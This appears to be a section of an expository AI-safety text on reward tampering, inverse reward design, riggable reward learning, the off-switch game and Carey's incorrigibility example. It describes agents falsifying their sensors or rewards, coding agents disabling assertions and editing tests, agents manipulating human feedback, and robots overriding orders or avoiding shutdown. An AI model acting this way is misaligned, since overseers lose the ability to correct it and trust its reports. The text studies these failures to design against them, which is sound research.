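The agent may also have no reward function to rewrite. Training uses the reward to shape the policy, but the finished policy can run without it. The 2021 paper models agents that keep learning from reward while in use, and mentions the common alternative of training an agent in one environment and deploying it in another. A gardener deployed the second way would still need its camera but might have no reward function. In that case, it would gain no reward by covering the lens either, though it might still do so if training had rewarded the habit.

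### Rewarding the modelled state of the world

Current-reward evaluation works because the agent can run its reward function on imagined inputs. The 2021 paper points out that the observation function is often harder to query, which makes it harder to have the agent judge every plan by what its present, unaltered sensors would show. The reward function takes a string of bits, but the observation function takes a state of the world, so the agent needs a model of the world before it can query the observation function. Once it has such a model, the designers may as well define the reward directly on the modelled state.

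Everitt and Hutter put the difference between the two designs into formulas. Let $B(s\mid a)$ be the probability the agent gives to state $s$ after action $a$, and $B(r\mid s)$ the probability it gives to receiving reward $r$ in that state. A reinforcement-learning agent and an agent with a utility function $u$ over states value an action as follows:

$$V^{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r \qquad\qquad V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

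The received reward does not appear in the second formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. In the garden, $u$ would count the plants that are wet according to the agent's model. The agent knows that standing under a bucket does not water any plants, so it scores both the bucket and the rewrite at 2 and keeps watering, which it scores at 7.

This is simple if the designers can write down the model in advance. For worlds they cannot describe completely, Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions, which work in two steps. The agent first finds the program $q_0$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the internal states of that program, weighting each possible sequence of states $z$ by its probability:

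$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

The designers write the utility function before the model exists, so they have to describe what they value, for example with text or images, and rely on the agent to find something in the learned model that fits the description. The agent starts pursuing its utility only after a training period in which it learns the model.

Hibbard tests the idea on a tiny world with three on-off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent observes $s$ and $v$, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches the hidden variable $r$. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite both observations with values of its choice. If it leaves its observations alone, it knows $r$ exactly, because $r$ always equals the value $s$ had one step earlier. $s$ follows a regular pattern but departs from it at random about once in 100 steps, so if the agent overwrites its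 observations, its guesses about $r$ soon become only 99 per cent reliable and then get steadily worse. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box.

The proof relies on that randomness. In a deterministic world, Hibbard says, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs its observations, so it loses nothing by altering them. Tomatoes dry out at random, so a gardener has a reason to keep checking them. Hibbard also acknowledges that he has shown the idea to work in examples but has not proved it for any broad class of agents. The description of what the designers value may match nothing in the learned model, or several things.

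Everitt and colleagues consider another remedy, a reward function that takes the whole history of observations and actions as its input, which Dewey called observation-utility maximisation in 2011. Such an agent evaluates the futures it predicts with its own function, so it has no reason to seize control of an outside source of reward. If the function counts only wet-looking tomatoes, however, the agent still scores highest by stepping onto the bucket square. The function must also use the record of actions, so that it can penalise any history in which the agent does this. In principle this always works if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the history shows whether the agent is following that policy and the function can reward only histories in which it is. In the grid with the fake diamonds, the function would reward the agent for going up one step, moving right and then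 stopping. But a designer who could write that function could more easily write the policy, and would already have to know about the bucket to penalise it.

A reward on the modelled state does not require this foresight, but the agent learns its model from the same possibly unreliable observations. A gardener that has worn the bucket since its first day has never seen a dry tomato, so its model may not include dry tomatoes. Training a model to predict observations pushes it to represent dry plants only if some future observation could reveal them. In the fake-diamond grid, future observations can reveal the true state, because the agent's view is clear at the start and a fifth fake diamond clears it again. Everitt and colleagues conclude that rewarding the agent's beliefs solves the problem, provided that the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and that they represent progress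 on the task. If the reward function misinterprets them, the agent may be able to score highly by getting into a belief state that the function wrongly counts as success.

Everitt and Hutter point out that those beliefs are hard to interpret when the model is a neural network, since designers may not be able to tell which internal state stands for a wet tomato. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) faces a similar difficulty. It gives a rule by which a neural network can preserve a learned disposition to care for others, and tests the rule against a falsified report and a hidden observation. The rule applies once the network has correctly judged who needs what, but the paper leaves open whether a large model that receives language forms the necessary description internally.

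The remedy can also bring back the resistance to correction that comes with current-reward evaluation. Further training may change what the model's internal states mean, and the reward function may then assign the wrong rewards. An agent that plans for this may try to prevent updates to its model, or to change the reward function to match. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive, so designers face the same choice about the agent's model of the world as they do about its reward function.

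Ordinary testing will not easily show whether an agent values states of the environment or its observations. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes these two kinds of agent and remarks that many toy agents could be either. Both kinds may behave identically where every state of the world produces a distinct observation; for example, both would water the plants in a garden without a bucket.

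### Where the asymmetry weakens

In the ten-tomato calculation, the counting rule is inside the agent, which can apply it to futures it only imagines. In standard reinforcement learning, the rule is part of the environment, and the agent receives the reward as a number in its percept (everything it receives at one step). Theorem 16 still applies, but the function it protects now only reads off the latest number.

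This reverses one of the results in the table. Suppose the agent edits the counting program so that it always outputs 10. If the agent judges plans by running the original program on the garden it predicts, the edit scores 2 and the agent rejects it. If it judges plans by the number it expects to receive, the edit scores 10 and the agent accepts it. For the second agent, the edit changes an input, much as the bucket does. The agent's aversion to altering its reward therefore covers only the function it uses to evaluate its predictions. Designers who think of the counting program as "the reward function" may wrongly expect the agent to avoid editing it.

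The argument from reach also fails for many software agents because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, the computer that stores their rewards is part of the environment. Everitt and colleagues give a partly real example in their 2021 paper. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to maximise the score directly.

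An agent that writes and runs programs may have access to the files that score it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which such agents disabled assertions, which are checks that stop a program when something is wrong, or falsified intermediate metrics. Disabling an assertion alters the scorer and falsifying a metric alters its input, but both can be done by editing a line of text, so in this setting a sensor is no easier to reach than the reward function. Users often give coding agents tests to pass, so a scorer may still be present after training, and some language models edit those tests.

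Easy access does not by itself give the agent a motive. A coding agent that judged its plans by the present tests would see that deleting a test does not help the program pass it. An agent that judged them by whether the final report reads "pass" would have no reason to prefer falsifying the report to deleting the test. The two kinds of tampering can still have different consequences later. A gardener that steps off the bucket square gets its view back at once, whereas an altered scorer stays in place until someone notices and repairs it. In a self-improving agent, which revises its surrounding software each round, the damage can accumulate because later versions inherit the modified components, according to *Auditing Harness Tampering*.

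## Inferring the intended reward from a flawed one

An agent can keep a fixed objective and still accept corrections if the objective is to maximise the intended reward, whatever that turns out to be. The designers' reward function is then evidence about the intended one. If the chess agent learns that its designers wanted instructive games, its estimate of the intended reward changes but its objective doesn't. Unlike the realistic agent, it therefore has no reason to refuse a correct repair. How well this works depends on the rule that turns evidence into an estimate.

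### A mixture of utility functions

In a passage that LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* quotes, Dewey proposes giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one. A rule gives each function $U$ a probability $P(U\mid h)$, which depends on the history $h$ of actions and observations. To value an action, the agent averages over the histories that might follow and, within each history, over the utility functions:

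$$V(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

The inner average uses the probabilities the agent would hold after that history, not the ones it holds now. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a drone that can take a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose each address is equally likely to be right, a correct delivery earns a reward of 10, a wrong one earns nothing, and phoning the customer subtracts 1. Guessing has an expected reward of 5. Phoning and then following the answer gives 9, because the drone will know the right address by the time it delivers. If it used its present probabilities throughout, it would value a delivery to either address at 5 whatever the customer answered. It would then value phoning at only 4 and would never phone.

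Like the mixture agent, the hedonistic agent scored the future by the functions it would hold later, and it installed the constant function 1. *Value learners and wireheading* says the mixture agent can't do this because its updates are an abstract process, not a physical one. The designers fix $P(U\mid h)$ in advance for every history, and the agent can't change that rule by editing a file. But if the rule counts as evidence something the agent can bring about by itself, the agent can still steer the result. Designers also need a source for the probabilities.

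### Reading a reward function in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the probabilities from a reward function that somebody wrote. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a proxy reward function that encourages reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and may drive into it if it follows the proxy literally.

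They assume that a designer tends to write a proxy that produces good behaviour, by the intended reward, in the environment she had in mind. The assumption covers no other environment. To make it precise, let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a path $\xi$, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava, and let the reward for the path be $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$, where $w$ holds a weight for each feature. Write $w$ for the intended weights, $\hat w$ for the proxy's weights, and $M$ for the environment Alice designed for. If $\hat\phi$ is the average list of features that a robot following the proxy would produce in $M$, then the probability that Alice writes this proxy is

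$$P(\hat w\mid w,M)\;\propto\;\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\hat\phi).$$

The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one of the best. The robot applies Bayes' rule to work backwards from the proxy to the intended reward:

$$P(w\mid\hat w,M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\hat\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the proxy, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the exponential term over all the proxies Alice could have written.

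For example, suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one of six steps on dirt and one of four steps that crosses a patch of grass. Each step reduces the reward by 1. The robot assigns equal probability to grass being harmless and to crossing it reducing the reward by a further 5. Alice can write a proxy that penalises grass, which makes the robot take the dirt route, or one that ignores grass, which makes it take the shorter route.

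If grass is bad, going round is worth −6 and going across −9, so with β at 1 Alice writes the penalty with probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-9})$, about 0.95. If grass is harmless, the values are −6 and −4, and she writes the penalty with probability 0.12. After receiving a proxy with the penalty, the robot is about 89 per cent confident that grass is bad. With β at 3, it would be 99.8 per cent confident.

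Neither route touches lava, however, so its weight adds nothing to any of these sums. Alice was equally likely to write this proxy whether lava is deadly or pleasant. Seeing the proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava, even if the proxy gives lava a weight of zero.

In larger problems, $Z(w)$ is hard to compute, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. In the first, the robot samples a limited number of proxies. In the second, it works out how it would behave under Alice's proxy on the training map, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.

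### Planning when the reward is uncertain

Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose the deployment map offers six steps on dirt or four steps that include one on lava, and the robot thinks the lava weight is equally likely to be +20 or −20. The average lava weight is zero, so with each step scoring −1, the short route scores −4 and the long one −6, and the robot drives through the lava. Maximising the average reward always gives the same plan as treating the average weights as certain.

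Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of possible weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the path that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\;\min_{w_i}\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi).$$

The lava route now scores −24, so the robot goes around it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same contrast in a gridworld where the learner knows every reward fairly precisely except that of one tile. When the learner plans with the average, it values the route across this tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2, so it crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the value of crossing drops to 2.7, so it goes around.

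Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better in the 2017 tests than taking it once for the whole path. With the step-by-step method, the robot needs only one sampled set of weights that makes lava look bad. For a whole path, a single sample has to capture the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. If the features are measured so that one action scores 0 under every candidate reward, the robot will choose that action unless every candidate gives the alternative a higher score. If the alternative is set to 0 instead, the robot will favour the alternative in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address this by comparing each path with a reference. If the reference is the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidate rewards differ strongly. They got the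 best results when the reference was the average features of behaviour on the training map, which makes the robot favour what it would have done there. A designer could predict that fallback more easily than a response to an arbitrary zero.

### Lavaland

The 2017 experiments took place in a gridworld named Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps had 5 per cent lava. The researchers compared the number of runs in which a robot using their method entered lava with the number for a robot that took the proxy literally.

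In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava. In another version, it has two sensors that agree throughout training. On the test map, the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target, so a robot that follows its proxy reward literally may head for the lava if that proxy relies on the second sensor. A robot that uses inverse reward design takes into account that a reward based on the first sensor would have explained Alice's choice equally well, so it goes to a target that both sensors identify.

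The tomato garden with the bucket has the same structure. In a garden without a bucket, plants look wet exactly when they are wet, so a proxy that counts wet-looking plants fits both readings equally well. Suppose the agent scores each plan under both readings and judges it by the lower score. Watering earns 7 on both, standing on the bucket square earns 10 for looks but 2 for wetness, and a sprinkler that waters all ten plants earns 10 on both. The agent ranks the sprinkler first and the bucket last, so it can tell the ingenious solution from the trick. This works only if the designers included actual wetness among the possible rewards and the agent can predict which plants are wet.

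Two harder versions of Lavaland remove the lava feature. The robot sees each cell as 50 numbers, whose distribution depends on the terrain. Alice, the designer, wants to give a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these terrains or trains a classifier on them and bases the reward on its output. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava here too, although Alice did not have lava in mind and the robot could not detect it directly. All methods did worse with the classifier, which labels every cell as dirt, grass or target and so has a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target.

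These results come from small maps, with a program in place of a human designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their method also needs the reward to be linear in the features, and the robot's candidates to include something close to the intended reward. If the features were each cell's red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would describe what Alice wanted. They add that their model of her mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic bias, and that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". In the garden, if the agent also considered that its designers might dislike the unfamiliar sprinkler square itself, it could reject the sprinkler along with the bucket. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gather that kind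 of extra evidence by asking people to compare runs.

More recent work also treats the true reward as uncertain but uses that uncertainty differently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, those sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so it does not need to infer which reward the designer meant. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken learning updates where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as a random variable unknown to the agent. It assumes that the proxy carries no information about the agent's environment once the true reward is given, much as Alice's proxy carries none about lava.

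### When the agent can steer what it learns

Alice finished her reward function before the robot acted, so the robot could not affect the evidence, but an agent that learns from people while it works can affect the evidence it receives. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observed that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values when it learns new ones. Its existing values may make it unwilling to learn, or give it a reason to manipulate the learning process.

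Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, made this objection precise for agents that maximise the same double average as Dewey's. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if it amounts to discovering a fact about the environment. Formally, each possible environment μ must fix the probability of each reward function $R$, so that the agent's estimate after a complete history $h$ is

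$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out, but not what there is to find. Unriggability is a weaker property. A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise the process is riggable.

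In the running example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent answers. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, asking either of them reveals a fact and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is instead an independent coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. The child still has influence, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on which of them the child asked.

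Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Theorem 4 gives a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour, over a large enough set of environments. The uninfluenceable process can involve reward functions that nobody had in mind. In the example of the coin-tossing parents, when both answer "banker", one such process assigns 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

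An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent receives the reward function for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the opposite reward function while keeping the same colour. Each reward function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent arranges the swap and then tries to lose.

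If the process is riggable, the agent may even choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose the mother would answer "banker", the father would answer "doctor", and asking the mother reduces either reward by 1. Asking the father is then better under both reward functions: it gives 10 rather than 9 under the banker reward, and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor reward. But the agent scores each choice by the reward function that the choice will produce, so it compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

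Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice of this kind. They also prove, in Theorem 7, that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to make such a sacrifice. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving mixtures, for example by multiplying one of them by three.

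### Tidying or cooking

Multiplying a reward by three may do harm, even though it does not change the best way of doing the job. For example, a household robot might have a switch that tells it whether to tidy, worth 5, or cook, worth 10. If the robot does not interfere, the human will choose tidying with probability 0.9 and cooking with probability 0.1. The robot can also set the switch itself, and it counts the reward for whichever job the switch shows.

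| What happens to the switch | Value if tidying is worth 5 | Value if tidying is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The human chooses | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 | 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 14.5 |
| The robot sets it to cooking | 10 | 10 |
| The robot sets it to tidying | 5 | 15 |

At the original scale, the robot sets the switch to cooking, although the human would almost certainly have chosen tidying. After the tripling, it sets the switch to tidying. The human's wishes are the same in both cases, and the robot never waits to hear them. Its choice depends on the units of the two reward functions, which a designer who wrote them separately may never have compared. Even someone who knew the human's habits well would need to know the scales to predict the robot's behaviour.

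The robot can also interfere without rigging. Suppose it can only spin the switch, which then lands on tidying nine times in ten, as often as the human would have chosen it. Spinning leaves the average reward function unchanged but lets the robot start work earlier, so the robot has a reason to spin. If the human's choice would have been independent of the spin, the robot does the wrong job 18 per cent of the time.

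### Asking what the human would have chosen

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence what that reward is. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward itself. The designers can remove the incentive to do so by telling the agent to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

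For the household robot, the correct job is the one the human would have chosen if the robot had left the switch alone. Setting the switch to cooking and then cooking is now worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the robot waits for the human's choice, which is worth 5.5. Tripling the tidying reward no longer changes what the robot does. The scales of the rewards can still matter if the robot must commit to a job before it learns the human's choice. It then values tidying at 4.5 and cooking at 1, but if the designers multiply the cooking reward by five, cooking is worth 5 and the robot chooses it.

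Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a four-by-three gridworld version of the career example. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. One agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and averages the two reward functions if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent adopts the answer the mother would have given if it had gone to her. The researchers trained both by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setting, and judged both by the mother's answer.

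When the mother was certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9. The ordinary agent first walked to the mother to get an answer it could already predict, and earned 9.5. When both parents were certain to answer "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and took the money. It appeared to earn 4.9 because its averaged reward function still gave half its weight to money, but it earned −0.1 under the correct reward function. The counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

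When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It scored 5.2 by its own measure, but its true reward was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. When the parents were certain to agree but "banker" and "doctor" were equally likely, both agents asked the father and received an average reward of 5.2. The experiments confirm what the theory predicts for such agents, but they assume that the mother's answer is correct and don't show how often practical learning systems have these incentives.

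The remedy requires designers to specify the hypothetical situation precisely, and even "asking a parent" needs a definition the agent can apply. Armstrong and colleagues add that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore don't have to write the intended reward correctly, but they must get the rule for learning it right in advance, and the agent will follow that rule even if it is wrong.

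### When the human is wrong about the world

An uninfluenceable process can also learn the wrong thing. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor will therefore make the agent press the unsafe switch, and any that gets the agent to safety will look wrong, because the supervisor expects it to lead to the unsafe state.

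Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward function human-sufficient if every policy the human expects it to produce would do what the human wants in the world as the human imagines it. They state in Theorem 1 that in some cases every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified in the real world. They conclude that in those cases a method like inverse reward design has no single true reward function to find. Even if the robot inferred perfectly that its supervisor wanted it to press the left switch, it would still end up in the wrong place.

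The example depends on what the supervisor can reward. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's formalism, the supervisor rewards actions taken in a state, and the agent cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can reward only pressing one switch or the other. A reward for reaching the safe state would have worked despite the confusion. But they cite evidence that people build both their goals and their own strategies for achieving them into reward functions, and a strategy may fail when the person is wrong about how the world works.

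They propose that the agent infer which states the human wants it to reach or avoid, since those expectations carry over from the imagined world to the real one. The agent uses the supplied reward function and a model of the human's beliefs to work out which states every optimal policy would visit in the imagined world and which states none would visit. It treats the first group as possible goals and the second as possibly forbidden. The agent then looks for a policy in the real world that reaches all the possible goals and enters none of the possibly forbidden states. If it cannot find one, it asks the human about particular states that stand in the way.

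They tested this in five kinds of gridworld where the human's model contained errors, such as a missing walkway or misplaced obstacles. The agent asked between 1.4 and about 14 questions per task on average, on grids of up to 144 cells. A modified form of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 of the human's expectations on average. The comparison is weak evidence about the original method, because the modified version skipped both the inference over reward functions and the cautious planning. Instead, it gave high rewards to all the possible goals and negative rewards to all the possibly forbidden states.

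The new method also had an accurate model of the human's mistaken beliefs from the start, and the experimenters answered its questions using the true list of goals and forbidden states. A real supervisor would have to answer them instead. A supervisor who had mixed up the switches could still do so, because the agent would ask which end state to avoid, not which switch to press.

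## What a human in the loop adds, in theory

A supervisor can give an agent evidence about the intended reward by answering its questions, approve or veto changes it proposes, or stop it altogether. The evidence helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. A veto works only if the agent submits its proposal and waits for an answer, and a stop works only if the agent has not interfered with its off switch. An agent that learns from people has a reason to use the evidence they provide, but it may still have no reason to accept a veto or let itself be stopped.

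### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which one human decision serves all of these purposes. A robot is designed to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It is considering an action $a$, worth $U_a$ to the person. It can take the action at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows $U_a$, either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

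Write $\pi(U_a)$ for the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains the robot

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U_a)\,U_a]-\max\{\mathbb E[U_a],\,0\}.$$

A rational person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting for such a person is never worse than acting immediately or shutting down, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad (Theorem 1), because the robot keeps all the good outcomes and gets 0 instead of the bad ones. This depends on the person's choice being linked to $U_a$. If lightning were equally likely to stop good and bad actions, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and shutting down, which is never higher than the better of the two.

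The action can be a change to the robot's own reward function. Suppose the robot has drafted a repair that is worth +10 to its designers if it is good and −15 if it is bad, and gives it a 0.6 chance of being good. Installing the repair without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. Asking a designer who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the designer makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, asking is worth

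$$0.6\times 10\,(1-e)-0.4\times 15\,e=6-12e.$$

Asking therefore pays until $e$ reaches 0.5, when the designer does no better than a coin toss.

If the robot instead gives the repair a 0.9 chance of being good, installing it without asking is worth 7.5 and asking is worth 9 − 10.5$e$. Asking is therefore the worse choice once the designer's error rate $e$ exceeds about 14 per cent. Most of the loss from these errors comes from good repairs that the designer blocks. A designer who judges a repair by reading it might well err that often, since two reward functions that look alike can produce very different behaviour. The game also leaves out the possibility that the robot manipulates the designer's answer.

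With an error rate of 0.2, the robot that is 90 per cent confident installs the repair, because it values this at 7.5 and asking at 6.9. If its estimate is right, the designers gain 0.6 because it didn't ask. If the true chance is only 60 per cent, the robot makes the same calculation, but the designers get 0 instead of the 3.6 that asking would have given them. A confident robot overrides people more often, and whether this helps or harms them depends on whether its model of their aims is right.

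Real people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who lets an action go ahead with probability $1/(1+e^{-U_a/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more random choices. If the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U_a)]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

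Here $\pi'$ measures how steeply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its utility, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because people overrule it more often when it is wrong. The second is what it would expect to lose if they overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so by this formula the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

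Designers could make a robot defer more by programming it to be less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. Suppose the repair has a 0.9 chance of being good, the robot is programmed to put the chance at 0.6, and the designer errs 30 per cent of the time. The robot would ask the designer, and the result would be worth 5.85 on average, compared with 7.5 if it acted without asking. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

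A robot with too little uncertainty about what a person wants has no incentive to defer to them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step in which the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the person's utilities from a signal. If the person is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about the estimate. The paper therefore warns against models that give a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

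### Obedience and autonomy

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the question to a person who gives an order in every round. The robot knows that the reward is a weighted sum of certain features of each action, but only the person knows the weights. A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. A second kind of robot treats the orders as evidence about the weights and takes the action its estimate favours. Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as how much more reward this robot earns than the obedient one.

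They prove that the best possible robot, which uses the average of its beliefs about the weights, is never expected to do worse than a robot that simply obeys. It obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else it can do better than obey, because a series of partly mistaken orders may still reveal what the person wants. As the robot learns, it comes to follow an order only when it is the best one available. The worse the person's judgement, the more the robot eventually gains, although it learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

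These results assume that the robot has the right list of features. Suppose it describes actions by two features, and the three available actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best one. The third action is best if the weights sum to a positive number, and the first is best if the sum is negative. A person may order the middle action for a good reason that the two features do not capture, but the robot can only treat the order as a mistake.

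Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose reward models had too few or too many features, in rounds with ten actions and a person whose orders were partly random. Robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less reward than a blindly obedient robot would have. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still ended up with the full advantage over a blindly obedient robot. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore err towards including too many.

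How the robot estimates the weights also matters. A robot that picks the weights under which the person's orders are most probable takes the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. The theoretically best robot can act differently after the same mistake, because it also relies on its prior beliefs, and misjudging the person's reliability changes how much those beliefs count. The first robot also nearly always obeys a person's first order. The exception is an order that no weights could justify, as in the three-action example.

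Milli and colleagues use this habit to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action if that order had been its first. If the match is poor, its list of features is probably wrong and it keeps obeying. A robot that made this check did better than one that did not when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

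A blindly obedient robot is easy to predict for anyone who knows what orders it will get, but it repeats every human mistake. The learning robot becomes less obedient over time even if nothing goes wrong, so its early behaviour is a poor guide to how it will later respond to an order to stop. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

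### When the robot doubts the wrong things

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people most need an off switch when the robot's program contains an error, and that such an error can remove the robot's reason to obey. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. Carey's robot doesn't know a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action is worth 2 − 52θ and the other is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot values the first action at 2 + 52θ.

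The faulty robot calculates that the first action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes it whatever the person advises. If θ is 1, which happens 5 per cent of the time, the true result is −50, and this lowers the average by 2.5. Since no run can yield more than 2, the person loses on average whatever advice they give. A shutdown option does not help, because the robot is uncertain about θ but rates the action as good under either value, and so has no reason to stop.

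Carey then considers a robot with hard-coded shutdown, which must switch off when told to. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the other one. The payoff is 1 in the nine cases out of ten where the program is correct and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the place where people can shut it down, it does so, and the result is again a loss on average.

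Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed robot shuts itself down and achieves nothing. The designers can instead set the reward equal to what the robot expects to gain from carrying on once it reaches the place where they can stop it. Its behaviour then depends on trivial details. It accepts the risk of shutdown if avoiding that place would leave it slightly worse off, but stays away if doing so brings a slight benefit, perhaps because it can reuse the parts of the off switch.

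The example is consistent with the theorems about deference, whose favourable conclusions for the person assume that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey argues that making the robot uncertain about the form of its reward function may not solve the problem, because no program can reason over every possible error, and the approximations it would use instead may contain errors too. The trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues can fail in the same way. If a robot's model of the world represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, the robot will appear to predict its supervisor perfectly and may then take the bad one forever. Carey would prefer a small, thoroughly checked shutdown module that can override everything else and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

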